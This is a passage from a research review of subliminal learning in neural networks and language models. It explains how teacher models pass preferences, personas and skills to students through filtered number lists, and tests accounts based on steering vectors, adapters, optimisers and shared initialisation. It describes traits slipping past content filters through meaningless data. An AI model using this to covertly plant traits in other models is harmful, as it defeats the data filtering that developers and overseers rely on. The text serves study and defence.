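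An earlier explanation, by Amir Zur and colleagues (2025), relied on links between particular pairs of tokens. If raising the probability of a number also raises the probability of "owl", a teacher that favours owls will write that number more often, and a student that learns to write it will favour owls too. Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still pass to the student when it trains only on tokens without such a link. Blank and colleagues add that such a link would make the animal more likely in any answer, but a student that names the cat as its favourite never names it as its least favourite.

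Divergence tokens may also explain why some preferences pass to the student best when the teacher doesn't sample. Nief and colleagues varied the temperature at which a Qwen teacher wrote its numbers. A preference for cats passed most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles passed more strongly at higher temperatures. Nief and colleagues suggest that a teacher that gives a divergence token a high probability writes it every time when it doesn't sample, whereas a teacher whose probability is split between several numbers shows that split only when it samples. The theorem doesn't cover a teacher that doesn't sample, because the student's targets are no longer the teacher's probabilities. Even a teacher identical to the student would change it, by making the student's top choices more likely.

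### Are number frequencies enough?

A teacher's preference could affect how often it writes each number, or how each number depends on the prompt and the numbers before it. Tang and colleagues separated these possibilities by building number lists that kept only the frequencies. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 answers by a biased teacher. Then they took lists written by the original model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those counts, so that no number depended on the prompt or the numbers before it.

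In Pythia-160M, real lists from teachers with a preference for dogs raised the student's probability of naming the dog to 0.730 on average. The synthetic lists raised it to 0.459, and lists from the original model left it at 0.011, so the synthetic lists reproduced 62% of the effect. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, they reproduced 40 to 92%. In four OLMo-1B models, from another family of open language models, they reproduced only 5 to 36% of a preference for elephants.

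The effect depended on which numbers the teacher used more often, not just on how unevenly it used them. Shuffling the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits reduced the effect to about the level of the controls in five of six comparisons.

In earlier experiments, Cloud and colleagues shuffled all the numbers across a teacher's answers, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the order and the link to each prompt. Students based on GPT-4.1 nano then acquired far less of the preference, and Schrodi and colleagues found the same with Qwen and Gemma. Both groups concluded that the signal lay in the structure of the sequences.

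Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the lists. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned their teachers on sentences that ended right after the animal's name, and these teachers tended to end their number lists early too. At the final checkpoint, the dog teachers used in the main comparison wrote an average of 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per answer, so their lists had almost no order to destroy. The synthetic lists had about ten numbers each, which gave the student many more draws from the teacher's frequencies. When the synthetic lists had just one number each, they kept 29% of the effect instead of 62%.

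Twelve other dog teachers wrote longer lists, averaging between 1.5 and 5 numbers. Synthetic lists based on these teachers kept only 11% of the effect at the final checkpoint, much closer to the earlier shuffling results. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same twelve fine-tuning recipes gave 54% when applied to an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Frequencies can evidently carry much of a preference in some models, but the 40 to 92% range doesn't reliably indicate how much they carry when a teacher writes longer lists.

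The synthetic lists replace the teacher's probabilities in each context with a single average over all contexts. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply because these lists are no longer the teacher's outputs. The preference can still pass to the student if the teacher's training made the same numbers more likely, or less likely, in most contexts, because averaging preserves that common shift.

### A teacher with the student's own weights

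A system prompt changes a model's outputs without changing its parameters. Let $f(\theta_0; s, x)$ be the outputs of the original model when it reads a prompt $s$ about loving cats and then a request $x$ for numbers. The student reads only the request, so its first squared-error step is

$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top\big(f(\theta_0; s, x) - f(\theta_0; x)\big)$$

This is generally not zero, and it can change the student's preferences. But the student starts at the teacher's exact position, so every step takes it further away, and the theorem doesn't cover what it learns on the way.

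The argument could still apply in a modified form. Suppose some small parameter change $d^*$ changed the model's outputs in the same way as the prompt, so that $f(\theta_0 + d^*; x)$ is close to $f(\theta_0; s, x)$ for every request. The student's step would then be about $\eta J^\top J d^*$, and its inner product with $d^*$ couldn't be negative. In effect, the student would move toward an imaginary teacher with the preference built into its weights. The theorem doesn't show that such a change exists, and for a long or complicated prompt, one may not exist.

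Teachers fine-tuned to have a preference avoid this problem, but they don't necessarily pass the preference on more strongly. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen teacher on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats. After nine passes through its numbers, students named the cat in 19.2% of answers, while students of a prompted teacher averaged 67.7%. This isn't a clean comparison of methods, because the two teachers may not have been equally biased while writing numbers. But the theorem still doesn't explain the stronger of the two effects.

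### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues argue that the prompt acts mainly through a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. The vector shifts the model's residual stream, the list of numbers it keeps for every token, which each layer reads and adds to. The researchers estimated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s, x) - h_0(n, x)\big], \qquad v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(n, x) - h_0(n, x)\big]$$

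Here $h_0$ is the original model's residual stream, $h_S$ is the trained student's, $s$ is the prompt about the animal and $n$ is a neutral prompt. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over requests for numbers. The first vector is the average effect of the animal prompt, and the second is the average effect of the student's training.

During training, the change in the student's residual stream lined up increasingly well with the teacher's vector. For a control student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Similarity alone doesn't prove that the vectors cause the preference, so the researchers added and removed them in four tests:

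| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher's vector to the original model and train a student on the numbers it writes | The student's preference rises well above the original model's | The student acquires about 50% of the usual preference |
| Remove the vector from the biased teacher while it writes | Nearly all the effect disappears | The preference does not pass |
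| Add the student's vector to the original model | The preference rises significantly | About 58% of the student's preference appears |
| Remove the student's vector from the trained student | Over 50% of the preference disappears | Over 80% of the preference disappears |

Removing the teacher's vector gave the clearest result, because almost nothing passed to the student without it. The student's vector explains less of the effect. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that for Qwen, neither adding nor removing it accounts for the whole effect, and they don't claim that steering vectors fully explain subliminal learning.

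The vector account also suggests why meaningless data can pass on a meaningful trait. Adding a vector for cats makes a model more likely to talk about cats, and it also changes the model's choice of numbers in ways that have no meaning outside that model. A filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student built on the same model can predict those numbers better by acquiring the vector, which also makes it more likely to talk about cats. Personas were also passed on through filtered data. A student trained on filtered number lists from a teacher prompted to be a pirate introduced itself with "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack".

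Even when the researchers added a random vector to a teacher, the student's internal activations shifted in a matching direction, but its behaviour showed no recognisable trait. The account therefore predicts that a preference will pass to the student only if the vector can produce it. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often a Qwen model named the animal when that animal's vector was added, and how often a student named it after training. The two rates correlated at 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and none of these four preferences passed to a student.

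Tang and colleagues question how much the vector adds to this prediction. They compared 102 Pythia-160M teachers fine-tuned to prefer dogs. Teachers with more effective vectors passed on more of the preference, but the strength of the teacher's own preference predicted transfer slightly better. After they accounted for that strength, the vector's effectiveness explained only another 0.3 percentage points of the variation. Both results can be right, because Tang and colleagues' teachers all preferred the same animal, while Blank and colleagues compared different animals. But a correlation between steering and transfer is weaker evidence for the vector account than the tests that add and remove vectors.

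A steering vector is a candidate for the imaginary displacement $d^*$. Adding a fixed vector at one layer is equivalent to changing bias parameters there, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. The theorem's first-order alignment therefore holds for a student that trains only such a vector, as Chen and colleagues' students did. Blank and colleagues found an alignment of this kind in Qwen. Compared with ordinary numbers, the cat-loving teacher's numbers produced a gradient that pushed the residual stream slightly along the teacher's vector.

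The teacher's vector only partly reproduces the prompt's effect. Adding the vector to the original model made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, but the improvement was only about 32% of that from supplying the actual prompt. The theorem can describe a student's movement toward the steered model, but it doesn't cover most of the prompt's effect on the numbers.

### The preference depends on the prompt

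Nief and colleagues found that a student's preference often doesn't carry over to conversations with a different system prompt. If the student simply added the same vector everywhere, the preference should appear in any conversation. The researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. Under that prompt, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals. That fell to 19.9% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT and 12.9% when the prompt was empty, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

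The students were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them called an adapter. The researchers could therefore switch the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except at that word. When they trained and tested with an empty system prompt, the effect instead depended on the adapter at the formatting markers that surround each message.

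The student's preference can be strong under one prompt and nearly absent under another, even though its parameters, and therefore their distance from the teacher's, are the same under both. This limits what the theorem can predict. The steering-vector account could still be right, since the student may learn the vector and add it only when the prompt contains a familiar word.

### Skills that a vector can't supply

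The digit classifier doesn't fit the steering-vector account. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with the student's weights frozen, so that training could change only the biases. This restricts the student to adding constants to its hidden layers, much as a steering vector does. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the same as guessing.

The difference probably lies in what each student has already learned. A pretrained language model can already write about cats, so adding the same constants for every input may be enough to make it express a preference for them. A network with random weights has learned nothing about digits, so to tell a 3 from an 8 it has to change how it responds to different images. Adding the same constants for every image can't help much with that.

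The two skills in *Beyond Owls* test the same limit in language models. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that made the original model match the subliminally trained students on either task. This is unsurprising for the random network, whose 420 parameters would be hard to convey in a prompt. The result means that at least some of what passes between models is not behaviour that a short instruction can bring out.

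They also searched for the best steering vector they could find, using gradient descent, and added it at a single layer:

| Test | Original model | Best steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, familiar range of inputs ($R^2$) | almost no valid answers | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, unfamiliar inputs ($R^2$) | – | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Letter counting, familiar range of counts | 27.3% | 48.8% | 59.8% |
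| Letter counting, counts outside the training range | – | 0% | 11.1% |

The vector matched the random-network student on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The student must therefore have learned something more general than a constant vector added at one layer. The experiment doesn't rule out a combination of vectors at several layers, or a vector that the student adds only in some contexts.

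The random-network experiment is also the closest language-model counterpart to the digit classifier. Its teacher learned a new skill by fine-tuning, so its weights had moved away from the student's starting point, and the successful student trained on most of the teacher's probability at each position. These conditions are much closer to the theorem's than the owl experiment's were, although training still ran for 20 passes through the data. The theorem also doesn't explain why moving partway toward the teacher gave the student this particular skill.

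### Do the optimiser and the adapter matter?

Most experiments with open models use LoRA and a version of the Adam optimiser, while the theorem assumes plain gradient descent on the model's own parameters. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

and trains only $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Normally $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so the correction starts at zero too. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the first plain gradient step changes the weights by

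$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\,A^\top A$$

Without the adapter, the step would be $-\eta G$. The factor $A^\top A$ keeps only $r$ randomly chosen directions, so for some choices of $A$ the step could lead away from the teacher. The average step over many random choices of $A$, with the same scale in every layer, points the same way as the ordinary step. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a low-rank adapter to work better than training all the weights.

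In practice, the effect is often stronger with adapters than with training all the weights. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at a range of ranks and found that the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. No preference passed when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect in three models when they trained all the weights.

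However, the best learning rate depends on the rank, so testing every rank at the same learning rate puts some at a disadvantage. When the rate is tuned separately for each rank, training on 10,000 number lists transfers a preference even at very low ranks. High ranks need more data. Tang and colleagues point to experiments in which training all the weights on 10,000 examples failed at every learning rate but succeeded with far more examples. Repeating the same 10,000 lists many times helped less than adding new ones, which is consistent with a fixed set of sampled tokens carrying limited information. It remains unclear why low ranks need so much less data.

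Researchers also disagree about the role of the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found in experiments with Qwen that students acquired the preference with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even with the learning rate adjusted so that both reached a similar training loss. They traced the failure to a small fraction of the adapter's parameters, whose very large gradients dominated the SGD updates and outweighed the weak push along the teacher's vector.

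To test this explanation, they ran Adam for one pass through the data, recorded how much it scaled each parameter's step, and applied those fixed scales to SGD in a new run. The student acquired the preference in that run, and also when they froze the 10% of parameters that Adam had scaled down most and gave all the others the same scale. So the student didn't need Adam's detailed adjustments, as long as the few large gradients didn't dominate the updates.

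Tang and colleagues' successful runs with SGD came from an experiment on Pythia-160M that tested both factors together, using one teacher that preferred dogs and one that preferred lions. They trained students with SGD or with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, updating either an adapter or all the weights, and tried a range of learning rates for each combination. With an adapter, SGD passed on the preference at least as strongly as AdamW, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher. When all the weights were trained, AdamW failed at all eight learning rates, while SGD passed on a weaker preference. At one of those rates, AdamW changed the students' predictions on ordinary text at least as much as SGD did, so too little training doesn't explain its failure.

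So neither Adam nor an adapter is necessary, though both can make the effect much easier to obtain. A failure at one learning rate or with one amount of data is weak evidence about other settings. Whether SGD produces the effect in larger models is still disputed. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce another group's success with it and couldn't.

The theorem describes SGD with trainable weights, and in Pythia this combination succeeded where AdamW failed. However, the learning rates were too high for a fair test of the theorem, because its guarantee covers only a small first step and these students moved far from their starting point. At the rates that worked best, their cross-entropy on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats. A rise of 1 nat divides the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 2.7.

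## Must the student and teacher start from the same parameters?

Under the theorem's other conditions, a shared start is enough to ensure that, to first order, the student's first small step doesn't lead away from the teacher. It doesn't follow that a shared start is necessary. A student that starts elsewhere might still move toward the teacher, or might acquire the trait without its parameters getting any closer to the teacher's. Zhang and Chen's experiments can't rule out either possibility, because all their students had a shared start.

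### Where the proof breaks

Suppose the student starts at $\theta_S$, some distance from where the teacher started. Let $e = \theta_T - \theta_S$ be the gap between the student and the trained teacher, and let $K$ be the student's Jacobian at $\theta_S$. The difference in outputs is $Ke + r$, where $r$ is again the error of the linear approximation. The inner product of the student's squared-error step with the gap is

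$$\eta\left(\lVert Ke\rVert^2 + (Ke)^\top r\right)$$

This expression has the same form as the one for a later training step. If the student and teacher start from the same parameters, $r$ is small at first as long as the teacher hasn't moved far from them. Two networks with independent random parameters start far apart, so $r$ can outweigh $Ke$ and the step can move the student either toward the teacher or away from it.

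In a linear model $r$ is zero at any distance, so the guarantee holds wherever the student starts. For example, suppose the teacher in the two-parameter model is at (2, 1), as before, and the student starts at (5, −3). On the input (1, −1), the student outputs 8 and the teacher outputs 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the student to (4.3, −2.3) and reduces its distance from the teacher from 5 to 4.02. A shared start therefore matters for the claim about distance only because real networks are nonlinear.

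Even in the linear model, the student's step doesn't follow the direction of the teacher's training. If the teacher started at (0, 0), training moved it by (2, 1), and the student's step of (−0.7, 0.7) has a negative inner product with that displacement. Most of the difference between their outputs comes from where the student started rather than from what the teacher learned. The same is true of two networks with different random initialisations, where the student has to learn the teacher's original random function as well as whatever training added to it.

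A made-up network illustrates what nonlinearity changes. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight, sets the result to zero if it is negative, then multiplies it by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results.

| | Unit 1: incoming, outgoing | Unit 2: incoming, outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 3 | 2, −1 |
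| Student | 2, −1 | 1, 3 |

The student is the teacher with its hidden units swapped. Both networks output $3x - 2x = x$ for positive $x$ and zero for negative $x$, so the distillation gradient is zero on every input. The student's parameters therefore never change, although they are 5.83 away from the teacher's.

Changing the student's outgoing weight from −1 to −0.9 moves the student slightly closer to the teacher and raises its output at $x = 1$ to 1.2. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 then increases the student's distance from the teacher from 5.763 to 5.765, because the step moves the student back toward the swapped copy.

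The units in a hidden layer of 256 can be arranged in 256! orders without changing the network's function, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A student that starts from its own random values isn't especially likely to end up with the teacher's order. This doesn't necessarily prevent it from acquiring a trait, since a student with the teacher's units in a different order behaves exactly like the teacher despite the distance between their parameters.

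In the digit classifier, the student trains on the auxiliary outputs but is tested on the class logits. If it learns the teacher's hidden units in a different order, it can still match the auxiliary outputs by reordering the weights that produce them. The weights that produce the class logits get no training, so they keep their original order and are applied to the wrong hidden units.

### Li and colleagues' five conditions

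Li and colleagues concluded that a shared start is a "strict prerequisite" for subliminal learning. They trained a teacher to 96.4% accuracy on digits, using a network with 100 hidden units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Students then trained on Gaussian noise for five passes, under these conditions:

| Condition | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Normal: same start, all layers free to change | 75.16% |
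| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Teacher trained from a different start | 9.52% |
| Same start, shared hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Same start, both output layers frozen | 73.11% |

The two 8.37% figures are effectively the same measurement. When the shared hidden layer is frozen, nothing that feeds the class logits can change, so the student's answers must be exactly the same as before distillation.

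The conclusion about a shared start depends on the row with 9.52%. Li and colleagues say only that this teacher was trained from a different initial state, and don't mention keeping either output layer the same. If they re-initialised the whole network, the student's starting weights differed from the teacher's in the hidden layer, the auxiliary output layer and the class logit layer. The result would then show that transfer fails when all three differ, but not which difference caused the failure.

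They also tracked a student that started from different parameters than the teacher for 1,500 steps, and found that its class logits barely moved in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss. This result has the same limitation, because a student could learn useful features in its hidden layer without its class logits moving in that direction, if its class weights can't use those features.

### Changing one part at a time

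Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, tested these differences separately. In their terms, the class head is the weights that produce the class logits, and the auxiliary head is the weights that produce the auxiliary outputs. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and, in the basic version, ten auxiliary outputs. Before distillation, they re-randomised one part of the student and left the rest at the teacher's starting values. The student then trained on 300,000 images of uniform noise with a squared-error loss. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds and varied the number of auxiliary outputs.

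- **New hidden layers.** With new values in the first hidden layer, the second or both, students did worse than with a fully shared start. They still learned to read digits when there were enough auxiliary outputs.
- **New auxiliary head.** Most of the effect disappeared, and adding auxiliary outputs did not bring it back.
- **New class head.** Accuracy stayed at chance for every number of auxiliary outputs.

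A student with two new hidden layers and ten auxiliary outputs shares only the two heads with its teacher. The heads hold 5,140 of the student's 271,892 parameters, or about 2%.

Brockers and colleagues then changed the student's architecture and kept only the heads in common. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher still scored above chance. So did a convolutional network, whose design shared no layer with the teacher's below the heads. It had two convolutional layers, then a layer of 256 units to fit the teacher's heads, and about as many parameters as the teacher (337,620 against 337,684). They trained it on noise that varies smoothly across the image, because independent random pixels don't reliably activate convolutional filters.

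The effect was much weaker in these tests than with a fully shared start, but the paper's best result also comes from students with new hidden layers. In that experiment, Brockers and colleagues used 500 auxiliary outputs and five million noise images, and froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head. The students averaged 96.82% on digits and their teachers 96.86%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. So a student can equal its teacher without a closely matched start.

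That experiment is quite different from the original puzzle, in which a student learns from a few meaningless numbers. If the auxiliary head is known, its 500 outputs are more than enough to work out the activations of the 256 hidden units, so the student was in effect copying the teacher's entire last hidden layer on noise images. It also had more in common with its teacher than the other students did, because a head with 500 outputs is large, and the two heads together made up about a third of its parameters.

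### What a shared auxiliary head does

Gradient descent with small enough steps brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's from any starting point, since the loss measures exactly that difference. The auxiliary head determines what this means for the hidden layers. Let $a_T$ and $a_S$ be the activations of the teacher's and student's last hidden layers on the same image. If both networks have the auxiliary head $W_h$ and their auxiliary outputs match, then

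$$W_h\,(a_T - a_S) = 0$$

The activations therefore agree in every direction that affects the auxiliary outputs, no matter how the layers below compute them. A shared head also fixes the order of the units in the last hidden layer, which removes the problem of swapped units. A student with a different auxiliary head can match the outputs with activations that are a distorted version of the teacher's.

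To estimate how much of the teacher's skill gets through, Brockers and colleagues assume that training shifts the teacher's activations for each digit along that digit's row of the class head. Let $w_c$ be this row for class $c$, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the size of the shift. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that affect the auxiliary outputs. The student reproduces only the part $\mu P w_c$, which raises its own logit for class $c$ in proportion to

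$$\mu\, w_c^\top P w_c = \mu\,\lVert P w_c\rVert^2 \approx \mu\,\frac{m}{n}$$

where $m$ is the number of auxiliary outputs and $n$ the number of hidden units. With 256 hidden units, three auxiliary outputs pass on about 1% of the shift, ten pass on 4%, and fifty pass on 20%. This agrees with the finding that students with new hidden layers need many auxiliary outputs.

Such a student may do no better than chance, although Brockers and colleagues argue that it should always beat chance because $\lVert P w_c\rVert^2$ is positive. The logit for a wrong class may rise by more than the logit for the correct one. Suppose a network has two hidden units, two classes with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a single auxiliary output that reads the direction (0.6, 0.8). For an image of the first class, the student's logits rise by $0.36\mu$ and $0.48\mu$. For an image of the second, they rise by $0.48\mu$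 and $0.64\mu$. If nothing else separates the logits, the student assigns every image to the second class and gets half of them right, which is no better than guessing. Averaged over many random auxiliary heads, the logits for wrong classes don't change, so this problem fades as the number of outputs grows.

The estimate also assumes that a student that matches the teacher on noise will match it on digits. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. The student that reached 96.82% shows that it can happen, but the match may be much poorer in a network of a different size or design.

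A student that shares the teacher's start needs far fewer outputs. Brockers and colleagues found that students with a fully shared start and a single auxiliary output could reach 82.9% accuracy, given enough noise images. By the formula, one output would pass only 0.4% of the shift to a student with new hidden layers. A shared start isn't necessary, but it greatly reduces the information the student needs from the teacher.

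A student can still drift toward its teacher when their auxiliary heads differ somewhat, if their hidden layers start from the same parameters. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary head. They calculated that if the noise is $s$ times as large as the head's own random weights, the average cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's parameter changes early in training should fall to at most $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ of its value without noise, or 71% when the noise is as large as the weights. The similarity followed this curve closely in the first hidden layer but fell faster in the second.

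The student can also partly recover from having a new auxiliary head, because that head receives a gradient and drifts back toward the teacher's. This works only while the two networks' hidden activations still resemble each other. The theory therefore predicts that a student with both a new auxiliary head and new hidden layers will learn nothing useful.

### Why a new class head always fails

Training the student cannot fix a mismatched class head, because it never changes that head. Brockers and colleagues prove that a class head drawn independently of the teacher's gives chance accuracy on average, however well the student has learned the teacher's hidden layer.

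1. Fix the trained student and take any test image. The ten rows of the class head produce ten logits, and the largest determines the answer.
2. Standard initialisation draws every row from the same distribution, so any reordering of the rows was equally likely.
3. Across all the reorderings, the row with the largest logit ends up in the correct position one time in ten.
4. The expected accuracy on each image is therefore 10%, and so is the expected accuracy on the whole test set.

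The result is an average over class heads, and a single student can do better by luck. If a student separates the ten digits perfectly but attaches the labels in a random order, at least two labels will be correct about 26% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 20% or more. A researcher who trained only one student could easily mistake this for weak transfer.

For transfer to work, the student's class head must resemble the teacher's after training as well as before. Brockers and colleagues argue that it usually does. At the start of training, the hidden activations for different digits are mixed together, so the class head gets little consistent signal, while training pushes the activations consistently along the directions of the head's existing rows. By the time the activations for different digits separate, they lie along those directions, and further training mostly lengthens the rows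 without turning them. Small differences between the two heads reduce accuracy only slightly, because the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the mismatch.

### When compatible heads aren't enough

Heads that match at the start can drift apart during training. Brockers and colleagues varied the size of the last hidden layer while starting each student from the same parameters as its teacher. As the layer grew, the students' accuracy first rose and then collapsed at very large sizes, although the teachers remained accurate. Freezing the student's auxiliary head greatly slowed the decline, but freezing the teacher's class head did not prevent it. Their explanation is that each row of the auxiliary head has only one direction that leads back to the teacher's row, while the number of directions in which random gradient noise can push it grows with the layer. A fully shared start therefore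 guarantees the direction of the first small step, but not that a trait will pass to the student over a whole course of training.

The student also needs roughly the right capacity. Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the student's first hidden layer from 8 to 4,096 units, with only the heads shared. Narrow students couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs. Very wide students fitted the noise images they trained on but had a much higher error on new ones, so they had not learned the teacher's function. The students' accuracy also fell much faster than the teachers' as the task got harder, with the number of classes rising from 2 to 47 on a dataset of handwritten digits and letters.

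Brockers and colleagues can't fully explain the dip in accuracy they report when the number of hidden units equals the number of auxiliary outputs. They also conclude in their appendix that a student needs both a similar start and a shared auxiliary head to perform well, which doesn't fit their best result. This requirement makes more sense when there are few auxiliary outputs, because sharing the heads alone then passes on only a few percent of the teacher's shift.

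### Do the two papers conflict?

The two sets of measurements are compatible. If Li and colleagues' teacher had its own class head, the proof implies an expected student accuracy of 10% regardless of what happened in the hidden layer, and they measured 9.52%. Brockers and colleagues would predict the same failure, because both heads differed between teacher and student. The successful transfers in *Learning Through Noise* all used the same heads for teacher and student, a condition Li and colleagues don't report testing.

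Li and colleagues treated the failure without shared initialisation as support for the view that shared initialisation is required, but their single-step formula shows only that it is sufficient. Without it, the formula gives no guarantee, but the student may still improve in another way, such as by learning to match the teacher's hidden activations through a shared head.

One could test this directly by repeating Li and colleagues' third condition, but giving the teacher and student the same two heads and redrawing only the hidden layer. With 20 auxiliary outputs and 100 hidden units, about 20% of the teacher's shift should pass to the student. That is about the same share as in *Learning Through Noise*, which used 50 outputs and 256 units, and where students that shared only the heads with their teacher did better than chance. If Li and colleagues' students still scored 10%, that would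 be strong evidence against the account based on heads.

So far, the evidence from digit classifiers suggests that the student and teacher don't need to share all their starting parameters. The student needs a class head close to the teacher's and an auxiliary head that is at least similar, but its hidden layers can start from unrelated values. Because the heads are part of the initialisation, saying that no shared initialisation is needed would overstate what Brockers and colleagues found.

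### Meaningless connections

Hadley and Gultepe give a different argument for why a shared start is needed in language models. They treat the teacher as roughly a random network that turns a preference for an animal into a slight change in the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers can produce the same preference in a student with the same accidental connections, but might produce another preference, or none, in a student with different ones.

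As Hadley and Gultepe state, the argument depends on the relevant connections not arising naturally when models train on similar data. If they do, two models could share them without starting from the same parameters. Their experiments don't settle this, because the teacher and student were always copies of the same model. When adding noise to the weights made the effect stronger, both copies had received the same noise. Adding different noise to each, a variant they mention for further work, would test the argument more directly, since transfer should then become weaker.

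The digit experiments support a limited version of this idea. Transfer depends on the student having nearly the same heads as the teacher, even though those heads are random and have no meaning. The hidden layers contain far more accidental connections, but these can differ completely without preventing transfer.

The counterparts of these heads in a language model are less clear. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, could serve as both, with the tokens for numbers acting as the auxiliary head and those for animals as the class head. They haven't tested this, and the proof about class heads doesn't apply here because it requires a class head that is random and never trained. A pretrained student's output layer has already been trained together with its hidden layers, and the token for "cat" stands for the same word in any two models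 with the same vocabulary. A language model might therefore need less in common with its teacher than a digit classifier does, and Tang and colleagues do report preferences passing between language models that shared no starting weights.

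## How much passes between different language models?

Cloud and colleagues' first experiments suggested that a preference passes through number lists only when the teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues describe this finding as no transfer between different base models, while *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* says transfer largely requires a shared one. Tang and colleagues point out that the failures to transfer, together with the theorem, made a shared initialisation look necessary.

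Small exceptions soon appeared. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. The Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's million lists also acquired a weak preference for cats; before training, it had never named the cat in 1,000 answers. That experiment had only one run per training setting, but smaller runs on 200,000 lists, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap between the Llama and Qwen students.

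Preferences seem to cross between model families more easily in ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two papers from 2026, by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues and by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, in which preferences passed between families through filtered natural-language text. But a filter can miss some of the meaning in prose, since a text with every mention of an animal removed may still contain associations that any language model would pick up. Number lists leave much less room for this, so they are a better test of whether two models need to have anything in common for a preference to pass between them.

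### Changing one ingredient at a time

A Qwen model and a Llama model differ in their starting weights, pretraining text, size and design, so weak transfer between them doesn't show which difference matters. To separate these factors, Tang and colleagues used small models that exist in many nearly identical versions. Their main set was PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia-160M variants trained on the same corpus but with different starting weights, different orderings of the text, or both. To compare corpora, they used OLMo-1B models pretrained on three different collections of text.

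The experiment had five steps for each pair of base models:

1. Fine-tune teachers from the first base model on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog". There were usually ten teachers, each with different training settings.
2. Have each teacher write number lists, filter them for format, and keep 10,000.
3. Train students from the second base model on each teacher's lists, using 30 to 56 combinations of settings.
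4. For each combination, train a control student on numbers from the teacher's base model before it had any added preference.
5. Measure the probability that each student gives the animal as the next word, averaged over 50 new sentence openings.

This produced more than 72,000 students, not counting the controls. Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether transfer was possible under any of the settings, so they judged each student individually instead of averaging the results. They counted a student as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control did for the same pair of models and the same animal.

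Some students would pass this test by luck. If the teacher's preference had no effect, a student compared with 30 controls would have about a 1 in 31 chance of ranking first, so about 3% of students would succeed, or 2% with 56 controls. The table gives the actual success rates and the median gain among successful students. A student's gain is its probability for the animal minus that of the control with the same settings.

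| Teacher's and student's base models | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **OLMo-1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
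| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The success rate in every row is well above chance. To check this, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the label "control" among students with the same settings and counted the successes again. In 20,000 reassignments, no row reached the number of successes seen in the real experiment. So a preference can pass through numbers between language models that share neither their starting weights nor their design.

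The gains between different models are mostly small, and the medians leave out every student that failed. A gain of 0.8 points would hardly be noticeable in conversation, although the original Pythia-160M models give these animals a probability of only about 0.1 to 1.2%. Some gains were much larger, including one of 61 points in a student whose teacher had different starting weights and a different data order.

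Training on number lists made these students more likely to name the teacher's animal, but not animals in general. Where transfer between different models was large enough to check, the probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1.

### Does a shared start still help?

The Pythia rows exaggerate the benefit of shared starting weights because they combine different mixtures of animals. More than half the students in the second row had dog-loving teachers, compared with a quarter in the fourth, and a preference for dogs passes on most strongly. The dog results alone allow a fairer comparison:

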